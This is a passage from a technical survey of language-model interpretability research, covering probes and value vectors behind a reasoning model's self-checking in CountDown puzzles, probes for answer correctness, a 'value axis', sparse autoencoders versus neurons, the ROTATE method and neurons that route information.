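| 27, 4971 | Invalid | inefficient, failed, disadvantage | successfully, successful, smooth |
| 27, 9766 | Invalid | impossible, neither, doesn't exist | might, maybe, sometimes |
| 29, 6676 | Valid | yes, exactly, yep | neither, not quite, never seen |
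| 27, 10388 | Valid | optimism, safely, relief | failure, bad, mistake |
| 30, 8233 | Valid | correctly, appropriate, accurately | wrong, incorrect, invalid |

The valid vectors tend to promote English words and the invalid ones Chinese words.

Reversing a vector often gives words of the opposite meaning, partly because of how Lee and colleagues chose the vectors. Their probe has one row of weights for "this" and one for "not", and each training example changes the two rows by equal and opposite amounts. The rows are therefore opposites, except for what remains of their starting values, and the valid and invalid vectors come from the two ends of a single ranking. A reversed invalid vector points towards "this", as a valid one does. But the selection doesn't determine which words a reversed vector gives. Reversing the vector of neuron 9766, for example, gives "maybe" instead of a word for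 success.

### Removing the value vectors

For the causal tests, Lee and colleagues took 300 puzzles that the model had solved and accepted as solved. They ablated some of the model's components each time it was about to give a verdict, then counted how often it failed to accept its correct solution within 100 tokens.

They first set the valid vectors in layers 18 to 36 to zero. These 950 vectors are 0.24% of the total (the paper gives 0.45%, which is the share for all 36 layers). On average, "this" remained the most likely token, but the paper is inconsistent about how far its probability fell. In the May 2025 version, it fell from 0.98 to 0.70 according to the text, but to 0.54 according to the figure and its caption. Another version gives 0.51.

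The word that gained also differs between the two figures. In the May version, Lee and colleagues show "yes" at 0.31 and "not" at 0.03, so the model still clearly marks its solution as right. In the other version, "not" is at 0.49 and the choice is almost even. Both versions conclude that the value vectors don't fully explain the verdict.

Ablating the invalid vectors as well made the model reject its correct solutions more often. This is surprising because these vectors promote words such as "failed", so removing them should make the model more likely to accept a solution.

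### Flipped vectors in a gated layer

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to negative activations. They argue that the invalid neurons are inactive after a correct attempt, which with SiLU means their activations are small and negative. A negative activation reverses a neuron's value vector, and these reversed vectors promote "success", as in the earlier worked example. Ablating the neurons therefore removes some of the support for accepting the solution.

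This reasoning is incomplete for a gated layer, where the sign of the activation also depends on the up term:

| Gate term | SiLU of gate term | Up term | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −3.52 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2 | 3.52 |

A "failed" neuron with a negative gate term promotes "success" only if its up term is positive. If both are negative, it weakly promotes "failed". A positive gate term with a negative up term also reverses the neuron's value vector, and much more strongly. The ablation suggests that the invalid neurons together pushed towards acceptance, which fits activations that were negative on balance. But it doesn't show whether these came from slightly negative gates or from negative up terms, which would require recording the two terms separately.

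The second term also complicates a geometric claim by Lee and colleagues. They define a neuron's receptive field as the set of residual streams that give it a positive activation. They describe the overlap of the valid neurons' receptive fields as a polytope, a region with flat sides, which the residual stream enters once the model has verified its solution. But SiLU keeps the sign of its input, so a gated neuron's activation is positive whenever its gate and up terms have the same sign. Replacing the residual stream x with −x flips the sign of both terms, so the activation stays positive, though usually weaker. The overlap therefore contains the negative of every residual stream in it, and isn't a single region around the "this works" states.

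### Three attention heads

The target number is in the prompt, so the model can check a result against it. *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown*, another post in the blog series, reports that when the model had just written the right number, some attention heads attended to earlier occurrences of that number. Switching off 29 heads, picked by eye from plots of attention, made the model reject a correct result. With the target 62, it wrote "68 - 11 + 5 = 57 + 5 = 62 (not 62 - 11 + 5)" and carried on. The value vectors for words like "success" were no longer active.

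In the paper, Lee and colleagues replaced this choice with a rule that selects the heads that give at least 10% of their attention to the target number when the model reaches the right result. In the May version, 33 of the 576 heads met this condition, almost all in layers 1 to 22. Ablating these heads stopped the model from accepting its solution in nearly every case.

They used the valid neurons to narrow the set down. An attention head multiplies the vectors it reads by a fixed matrix M and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. If this result matches a later neuron's gate and up vectors, the head helps to activate that neuron. For N valid neurons, the score of a head is

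score = (1/N) Σ SiLU(gateᵢM)·(upᵢM)

Here gateᵢM and upᵢM each have one entry for every number in the head's input. The dot product adds up the activations the neuron would have if each of these numbers in turn were 1 and the rest were 0. The score can be computed from the model's weights alone, but it is a rough guide. A real input combines all the numbers at once, and because SiLU isn't linear, the separate activations don't add up to the real one. Lee and colleagues also point out that the score ignores the layers between a head and a neuron, as well as interactions between heads.

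The researchers ablated heads one by one in order of score until the model accepted none of its correct solutions. With N = 200, this took only three heads (10, 11 and 14 in layer 17). Ablating them also reduced the activations of most of the top valid neurons to about zero or below. So the value vectors seem to respond to a comparison that attention heads have already made, and then strengthen its result.

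Because the search stops only when the ablation always works, the success of the final set is not a separate finding. The informative result is the number of heads, which varies with the ranking method:

| Ranking method | Heads needed |
|---|---|
| Score with 50 valid neurons | 15 |
| Score with 100 valid neurons | 6 |
| Score with 200 valid neurons | 3 |
| Score with 300 valid neurons | 12 |
| Attention to the target number | 8 |
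| Similarity to the neurons' average input weights | 17 |
| Similarity to the probe direction | 17 |

For 100 neurons, the paper gives the number of heads as "100" but lists six. Ranking the heads only by their attention to the target needed fewer heads than two of the four versions of the score. The lists are better evidence for the three heads, because all seven include head 14 of layer 17, six include head 10 and six include head 11. In the lists for 50, 100 and 300 neurons, the last head completes the set of three.

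The ablation can also make the model's output differ from a probe's prediction. Switching off heads in layer 17 can't change the residual stream in earlier layers at the same position, so a probe at layer 10, for example, would still predict "this" after a correct attempt, while the ablated model writes "not". The earlier layers contain enough information for a probe to predict the normal verdict, but the model needs the later heads to reach it.

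### The base model and a larger reasoning model

The value vectors for success and failure existed before reinforcement learning. *Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models* (2025), also from the blog series, compares the relevant weights before and after training. The value vectors and attention heads had a cosine similarity of 1 across the two versions, and their lengths usually changed by less than 0.00001.

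Lee and colleagues repeated the ablations on the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, with five worked examples in the prompt so that it would use the same format. Ablating the larger set of heads again worked in almost all cases, counting those where the model first rejected a correct solution and later accepted it. Ablating only the three heads worked less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in the three heads. That is possible even though the weights barely changed, since many tiny changes can add up, as they did with DPO. But the prompts also differed, and the five added examples may have caused other heads to contribute.

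The results were weaker still in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. Its residual stream has a different number of dimensions, so Lee and colleagues could not use the CountDown probe directly. They fitted a linear map between the two models' embeddings of 100,000 tokens and applied it to the probe direction. The mapped direction led them to value vectors with similar word lists, with words such as "successfully" and "no problem" on one side and "inappropriate" and "fails" on the other.

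Stopping the larger model from accepting its solutions at first required ablating 351 of its 1,920 heads, or 18%. Even then, it usually corrected itself. In one example it first marked a correct attempt as wrong, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The 351 heads came from a set of 552 that gave at least 5% of their attention to the target. With the original 10% threshold, the ablation fully worked in only 0.4% of cases and partly in 25%. With a threshold of 2.5%, the model often abandoned the format.

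### What the verdict label measures

The probe's label is the verdict that the model writes, which usually matches whether the attempt is correct, but not always. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38, and first tries 87 − 38 − 3. This equals 46, but the model miscalculates it as 113 and writes "(not 46)", so the label marks a correct attempt as wrong.

A short program could predict nearly all the verdicts by comparing the last number before the bracket with the target, so a probe has no practical use for prediction here. It can still show something about the model, because a linear probe can't make this comparison by itself if the two numbers are stored separately.

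Suppose the result and the target can each be 28 or 46, and each number has its own directions in the residual stream. The probe's score is then a sum f(result) + g(target), where f includes the constant b. To accept only matching numbers, it would need

f(28) + g(28) > 0 and f(46) + g(46) > 0

f(28) + g(46) < 0 and f(46) + g(28) < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives a positive total, and adding the last two gives a negative one. Both totals contain the same four terms, so no linear probe can satisfy all the inequalities. This is the XOR problem, in which opposite corners of a square belong to the same class. An attention head can make the comparison because it multiplies a vector from one position by a vector from another, and the resulting score is high when they match.

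Near-perfect accuracy from a linear probe is therefore evidence that the model has already combined the two numbers in some way. Accuracy just above 90% would be less convincing because failed attempts usually outnumber successful ones. Unless the data are balanced, a probe that always predicts "not" may also score well.

The token at which the probe reads the residual stream also matters. The paper gives this as the token before the bracket. *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero One Step at a Time* gives it as the bracket itself, and its word lists for the last layer's probe match those in the paper. At the bracket, the model chooses between "this" and "not" by taking the dot product of each word's output embedding with the final residual stream, so a linear probe on the last layer could be learning only the difference between the two embeddings. That wouldn't explain why probes on the early layers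 were also accurate.

Steering has a similar weakness, since the blog post's few examples don't show that the model uses the probe direction to check its arithmetic. In these examples, adding the "this" row of the probe to layers 24 to 36 made the model accept wrong results. When the target was 46, it reached 52, wrote "Yes, we got it!" and gave the attempt as its answer. In another case it wrote "Indeed" after a wrong result but then continued with "No luck". According to the post, it is likely that the probe direction is just a mixture of synonyms for "correct" and "incorrect", and that steering raises the probability of these words.

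### Predicting whether an answer is really correct

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made very small transformers check their own work more often but did not reliably reduce the errors in those checks. A probe trained on a model's verdicts on its own answers will reproduce such errors.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, avoided this by basing their labels on the correct answers. They studied six reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and a set of logic puzzles (KnowLogic). They split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare the answer in each part with the correct one. The probe's input was the last layer's activations at the end of each part. The probe could have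 a hidden layer, but in many cases the best settings they found gave a linear probe.

On new problems from the dataset they were trained on, the probes generally had an AUROC above 0.7, although one probe for the logic puzzles reached only 0.67. One probe exceeded 0.9 on AIME, a hard math competition. Their predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, was usually 0.10 or less but reached 0.14 in one case.

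The probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B worked less well across subjects:

| AUROC by training data | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The calibration error of the transferred probes rose to between 0.25 and 0.31 on AIME. A probe can therefore rank answers well on new data while giving misleading probabilities.

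The correct answer isn't in the prompt, as it is in CountDown, so the probe can't judge an answer just by comparing two numbers in the text. But it may have learned which problems are easy. A model often reaches several answers to the same problem, and these tend to be right or wrong together, so a probe that only distinguished easy problems from hard ones could have a high AUROC without checking any answer. Testing the probe on right and wrong answers to the same problem would rule this out. The AIME scores also rest on only 30 test problems.

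Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long chains of reasoning. That probe did much worse on MATH than the reasoning model's probe. The researchers take this as a sign that training on long reasoning gives a model better information about whether its answers are correct. However, some of the gap may come from the amount of training data. Llama gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

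The probe helped decide when the model should stop reasoning. On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 88.6% accurate when it completed its reasoning. Stopping at the first answer that the probe gave a probability above 0.85 of being correct saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% using the probe.

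Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has information about correctness but doesn't use it efficiently. The savings show that the model often continues after reaching the right answer, but a probe for problem difficulty could also save tokens, by stopping early on easy problems and not on hard ones. The probe can also predict success before an answer begins, which is harder to explain as the model checking that answer. In a later paper, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues use a model's internal vectors to judge answers because other methods can respond to style or rely on poorly calibrated word probabilities.

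### An axis for expected success

A model may also represent how well it is doing before there is any answer to check. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B. They use "value", a reinforcement learning term for expected future reward, to mean the model's chance of reaching its goal. This sense of the word is unrelated to MLP value vectors.

They built the axis from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule, and compared the residual stream before and after the point where the text satisfied it:

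v = average over conversations of (mean x after − mean x before)

This gives a direction without training a classifier. The direction separated the tokens before and after that point with an AUROC above 0.95 on rules not used to build it. Position alone could explain part of this score, because the tokens with higher expected success always come later in the paragraph.

Tests on other tasks make it unlikely that position explains the whole result. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 AIME questions and then asked whether it thought each answer was correct. The reading along the axis was higher on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the order reversed, so the axis doesn't simply detect the word "yes". The reading before the model replied also predicted whether it would express confidence, with an AUROC above 0.75. The reading fell when the model backtracked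 with words such as "Wait".

Steering along the axis in layer 21 changed the model's behaviour in the same way. Pushing towards high value made it more likely to call its answer correct and less likely to backtrack. When the question was reversed, the same push made it say "yes" less often. This is stronger evidence than the CountDown examples, where steering may just have promoted words of approval. It shows an effect on expressed confidence and persistence, although a confident model can still be wrong.

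A test with computer code shows that a high reading along the axis is not the same as correctness. Jiang and colleagues altered 225 correct programs. The axis separated the originals well from versions with shuffled lines (a difference of 1.05 standard deviations), and also from versions in which all variable names were single letters (0.69). Consistent renaming doesn't change what a program does, yet it lowered the reading more clearly than real bugs did. The reading may therefore depend partly on how familiar or readable the code looks.

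Training can also raise the reading without making success more likely. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train each of 50 models to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest reading among the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When they asked 20 of these models to solve programming problems and use the preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence, although a variable's name does not affect whether a program works.

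## Whether a single neuron is the right unit to read, 2023 to 2026

The studies of toxic text and self-checking read each value vector on a probe's shortlist as a list of words with one theme. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to or promote several unrelated concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) give the example of neuron 6528 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, whose value vector combines words for riding ("ride", "bike"), parents ("mother", "father") and machinery ("mechanical", "mechanism").

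A probe's ranking of value vectors doesn't show whether a neuron also promotes concepts other than the one being probed. If a value vector is an equal mix of two perpendicular concept directions, its cosine similarity with each is 0.71, so a probe for either concept would rank the vector near the top.

### Why neurons mix concepts

The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, but any given text involves only a few of them, so concepts can share neurons without much confusion. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if concept A sets their activations to (1, 0), concept B to (−0.5, 0.87) and concept C to (−0.5, −0.87). Each concept's score is the dot product of the activations with its pattern, with negative results replaced by zero. If only A is present, A scores 1 and the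 others score 0. If A and B occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each score about 0.5.

Concepts can therefore share neurons as long as they rarely occur together. But in this example, the first neuron responds to all three concepts, and the second responds to B and C with opposite signs. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time would have trouble identifying the three concepts.

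### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

From 2023 on, many researchers tried to recover the underlying concepts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes an SAE as a network trained to reconstruct one of the model's internal vectors from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec f + c

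and training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fⱼ. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that each input uses few features. An SAE with three features could separate A, B and C in the example above. Each feature has an output vector, a column of W_dec, which one can project onto the vocabulary like a value vector.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it acts as a wider and sparser substitute for the layer.

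The case for these methods is that a model's concepts need not line up with its neurons, so features should be the units of analysis. Sparsity also makes the analysis manageable. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, but when *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared two versions of a prompt using sparse autoencoders with about 100 active features per layer, only 10,700 to 31,100 features per example changed. Features can also be used to steer a model, and researchers have found readable ones in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

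Like a probe, an SAE is trained on data, so its features may belong to the SAE rather than to the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that SAE reconstruction leaves an error that nobody can interpret, and that learned features can themselves be polysemantic. Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts.

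### Neurons and learned features on the same tests

In October 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* applied SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs, to the neurons of five models from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B. The table shows some results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Units | Variance explained, Gemma | Sparse probing, Gemma | Auto-interpretation, Gemma | Auto-interpretation, Llama |
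|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Transcoder features | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.79 | – |
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Neurons with random weights | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Variance explained measures how much of the original vector the units reproduce. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can predict properties of a text from the units' activations. In auto-interpretation, a language model summarises the texts that activate a unit, then uses its summary to predict whether the unit will activate on other texts.

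SAE features were easier to summarise than neurons by about 0.07 in both models. Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token nearly closed the gap, but those ten explain only 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama.

The last row matters most for the paper's conclusion. In Gemma, the trained neurons beat random neurons by only 0.03 on auto-interpretation, while the SAE beat random neurons by 0.10. In Llama, the margins were 0.10 and 0.16. The raw scores are close, but much of each score doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

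Results on the other metrics are mixed. SAEs were better at separating two concepts that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. They scored 0.17 against 0.04 for neurons in Gemma, and 0.22 against 0.05 in Llama, although the researchers found this metric highly unstable. Neurons were less likely to split a simple concept across several units. The methods scored similarly on a pair of tests that try to change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. All methods scored at least 0.94 for leaving other attributes alone, but at most 0.012 for changing the intended one. An edit that does nothing would pass the first test and fail the second, so these similar scores are weak evidence that neurons and SAEs are equally good.

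For 50 randomly chosen units of each kind, one author also read the ten texts that activated the unit most, without knowing which method it came from. The author found a clear pattern for 14 neurons, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features, although 16 of the 27 transcoder patterns were superficial, such as a particular word. By this count, 72% of neurons in the layer have no clear pattern.

The transcoder mostly learned different directions from the neurons' value vectors. Only 527 of the layer's 9,216 value vectors had a cosine above 0.9 with some transcoder feature, and 41% had no cosine above 0.3 with any feature. There was a readable pattern in 23 of 50 value vectors with a close counterpart, compared with 9 of 50 without one. The transcoder may have split mixed neurons into their components, or it may have learned features that the layer doesn't have, and this comparison isn't enough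 to determine which.

The neurons a probe selects aren't a random sample, so they may well be more readable than these. But the judgements here are about the texts that activate a neuron, whereas the probe studies mostly examine the words its value vector promotes. A neuron whose value vector promotes a clear set of words can still be active on texts with nothing obvious in common.

### Small groups of neurons

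Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Those studies compared SAE features with the individual coordinates of an MLP layer's output vector instead of with the neurons' activations. The nonlinear function gives neurons a special status that the output's coordinates lack.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, they measured how much higher the logit of "have" was than that of "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the top ones and set the rest to their averages. If D is the resulting difference, then

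faithfulness = (D_kept − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D_full comes from the intact model and D_none from ablating everything. Using activations instead of output coordinates made the required set about 100 times smaller. With a better ranking method, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness, similar to SAE features. The test used four simple sentence templates, and it shows that few neurons are needed, which doesn't make each of them readable.

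In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. On ten million prompts, they estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability. They kept the top five neurons per layer and grouped those that appeared together unusually often. This produced thousands of groups, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, closing brackets and multiplication.

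One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Ablating all six changed the model's predictions by a median of 4.99 in KL divergence. Ablating all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that rank among the most influential on over a fifth of all prompts, changed the predictions by only 0.053. Ablating the six alone changed the predictions more than ablating them together with the other neurons (3.15), which suggests that the others promote wrong words when the six are missing.

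Removing any one of the six had almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. A neuron on a probe's shortlist may therefore matter as part of a group even if ablating its value vector alone barely changes the output. Ranking by cosine may also miss some of the group, because its members share an effect on the prediction but their value vectors can point in different directions.

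These groups cover only part of what the model does. In 10.3% of cases on new prompts, a group of up to 128 neurons could explain at least one layer's contribution. The share fell to 3.3% when the explanation had to cover at least twelve layers.

### Splitting a neuron's weights into channels

Avrahamy and colleagues keep the neuron as the starting point but split its weight vectors into parts. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that have a sharply peaked vocabulary projection. It measures peakedness by kurtosis. If z is the list of token scores, with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

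Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/s)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. A few extreme scores raise it sharply, because kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean. Suppose a vector gives 100,000 tokens bell-curve scores, except for 50 related tokens that it raises by 10 standard deviations. Its kurtosis is about 4.5. An equal mix of this vector and a similar one for another concept, kept at the same length, raises 100 tokens by only 7.1 standard deviations each, and its kurtosis is about 2.3. Mixing concepts lowers kurtosis, so maximising kurtosis should help to separate them.

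There is some evidence for this in real models. Earlier work had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that encode single concepts. Their median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, because these neurons are defined in part by having a clear theme in their vocabulary projection. In another OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something learned.

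For a weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a new vector v that minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where z is now the vocabulary projection of v. The first term rewards peaked scores, and the rest penalises moving away from w. To keep the length fixed, the method obtains v by reflecting w with a matrix defined by a learned vector h:

v = Rw, with R = I − 2hhᵀ/|h|²

A single reflection, with h = w − v, can turn w into any vector v of the same length, although the name suggests a rotation. This explains why Avrahamy and colleagues gained nothing by adding a second reflection.

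The researchers call each result a vocabulary channel. To find more channels, they mask every token whose score is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, then run the method again. Without masking, repeated runs mostly found the same direction. They extracted 50 channels from each weight vector. In a test with four random starting points, the matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

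Channels can separate a neuron's different effects, as in neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma. This neuron has a positive activation on text about opposites, such as code with minus signs, and a negative one on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Some channels of its value vector strongly promote a few tokens, including "negative" and "positive". Others strongly suppress a few, including "until" and "waiting", which the neuron therefore promotes when its activation is negative. Kurtosis is the same for v and −v, so Avrahamy and colleagues use skewness, which averages cubes instead of fourth powers, to tell promoting channels from suppressing ones.

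### How well the channels describe a neuron

The channels were tested using descriptions that a language model wrote from each channel's top tokens and the texts that best matched it. For each description, a model then wrote 40 sentences that fitted it and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In the completeness test, a language model read a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five, four of which belonged to other neurons.

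| Faithfulness / completeness | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.60 |
| SAE, existing descriptions | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.49 |
| SAE, descriptions made as for ROTATE | 0.49 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.42 |
| Random | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.20 |

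These tests used the gate vectors of 100 random neurons per layer. The SAE baselines used the 15 features closest to each gate vector. Those SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose weights, so the result doesn't show that ROTATE is better than SAEs in general. ROTATE's completeness may also benefit from having 50 channels that a text could match, compared with the baselines' 15 features.

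### Whether ROTATE could find words in any vector

ROTATE rewards peaked token lists, and people and language models easily find themes in such lists. The penalty for moving away from the original vector w is a weak safeguard. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and a vector with a cosine of 0.9 to w can still have a component of √(1 − 0.9²), about 0.44, in any direction perpendicular to w. If that direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the embeddings of some related words, their scores rise by 0.22 times the embeddings' length. A random vector's scores are typically about 0.02 times that length, so the method could raise those words' scores by about ten standard deviations even if the neuron had nothing to do with them.

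ROTATE often settled on "glitch tokens", rare tokens with extreme embeddings, until the researchers excluded them. In a check on 20 gate vectors, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 in the gate vector's own projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this to mean that the channels reveal words that ordinary projection misses, but randomly chosen tokens would also have a median rank near the middle. If the same holds for value vectors, a word can stand out in one channel even though the neuron as a whole does not directly promote it.

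The faithfulness test is a better safeguard than the word lists because it measures the neuron's activation on new sentences. ROTATE scored two to three times as high as the random baseline. Two simpler methods did no better than chance on a small sample of Gemma neurons. One repeatedly took and masked the top 50 tokens of the original projection, and scored 0.10. The other, FastICA, maximises kurtosis like ROTATE, but over token embeddings similar to the neuron's weights, and scored 0.25. Maximising kurtosis is therefore not enough by itself to pass the test.

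Avrahamy and colleagues also removed channels from the weights by subtracting (w·v)v from w, with v scaled to length 1, the same way ProFS removes toxic directions. They matched each text that strongly activated a neuron to the channel with the largest dot product x·v. Removing that channel from the gate vector brought the activation close to zero, while removing another channel left it almost unchanged. This is partly due to the set-up, because the ablation lowers the gate term by (w·v)(x·v) and they chose the channel with the largest x·v. But the set-up doesn't guarantee that one channel accounts for nearly all of the activation, or that removing others does so little. If the channels were slight variations of w, removing any of them would have affected every text.

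To test value vectors, the researchers inserted one into a prompt in place of a word and had the model repeat it. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's top tokens 87% to 90% less common in the output, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more common. This shows that the model can decode the channel's words from the vector. However, the researchers had to multiply the vector by as much as 400 and insert it at the first layer, so the test doesn't show what the neuron contributes when the model writes ordinary text.

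ROTATE could still help check a probe's shortlist of neurons, since 100 neurons take less than half an hour per layer on one GPU. Comparing the probe direction with each channel would show whether the match comes from one concept among several. A stricter control would be to run the same procedure on random vectors of equal length.

### Neurons that indicate a route

Some neurons may have functions that no word list describes. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, examined the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and found seven neurons that are active on most tokens. An eighth, neuron 2123, was active on 94.7% of tokens for which none of the seven was active, but on only 0.5% of those for which all seven were. Without the seven, the layer's output was 2.8 times as large. Neither an untrained model nor any of 1,000 random sets of neurons with similar activity rates showed such a strong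 pattern.

Balogh first described neuron 2123 as triggering extra processing, but he reports in *Darkness Visible* (2026) that setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. The neuron indicates how the layer is processing a token but doesn't control that processing. A probe could easily pick out such a neuron because its activation predicts what the layer will do.

A large contribution to a layer's output also doesn't imply a large effect on the model's predictions. Neuron 2123 and four others, which promote common words such as "the" and "and", supply 54% of the layer's output on the tokens where neuron 2123 is strongly active, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Removing ten neurons that mostly suppress wrong candidates raises perplexity by 1.3%, although they supply only 23% of the output.

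Balogh also repeated the search for "knowledge neurons" in this layer, using 20 factual prompts. Several of the same neurons ranked near the top for 16 to 19 of the prompts, although each prompt asked for a different fact. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons route information rather than store facts, because they push the output towards common words and interfere with answers that attention has already supplied.

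This evidence comes from one layer of one small model, so it doesn't rule out that earlier MLP layers store facts. The original work on knowledge neurons used a different model, BERT. The two papers also report different figures for how often neuron 2123 has an activation above 1, with 6.2% of tokens in one and 11.3% in the other.

A value vector can affect the model's output even when it is unreadable. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that their method misses neurons that regulate the model's confidence or track word positions, because these neurons can work through directions unrelated to particular words.

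### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

A neuron's role may also depend on how a problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same arithmetic problems in symbols, words and Python code. For each format, they ranked neurons by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with one from a different problem. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

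They then ablated all MLP neurons from layer 16 on except the shared ones. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved almost all of the model's performance. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same neurons, and that failures come from wrong activations. The first claim has good support, but the second is less certain because the model had already computed the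 answer in the successful run. Copying the activations of neurons that promote the answer's token could correct the output even if the original error arose elsewhere, for example in attention.

The neurons' roles were less stable across formats than their importance. Naganna and colleagues assigned each neuron to one or more types, such as responding to a range of input numbers or promoting results that end in a certain digit. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. The overlap between types across formats was higher, at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most neurons kept part of their role.

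Since value vectors are fixed, differences in a neuron's role must come from its activations. If a probe trained on symbolic sums identifies a value vector, the same neuron may well matter in word problems too. But its description still needs to be checked against its activations on word problems, because the list of tokens it promotes is the same in both settings.

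## Predicting behaviour from mid-layer activations, 2023 to 2026

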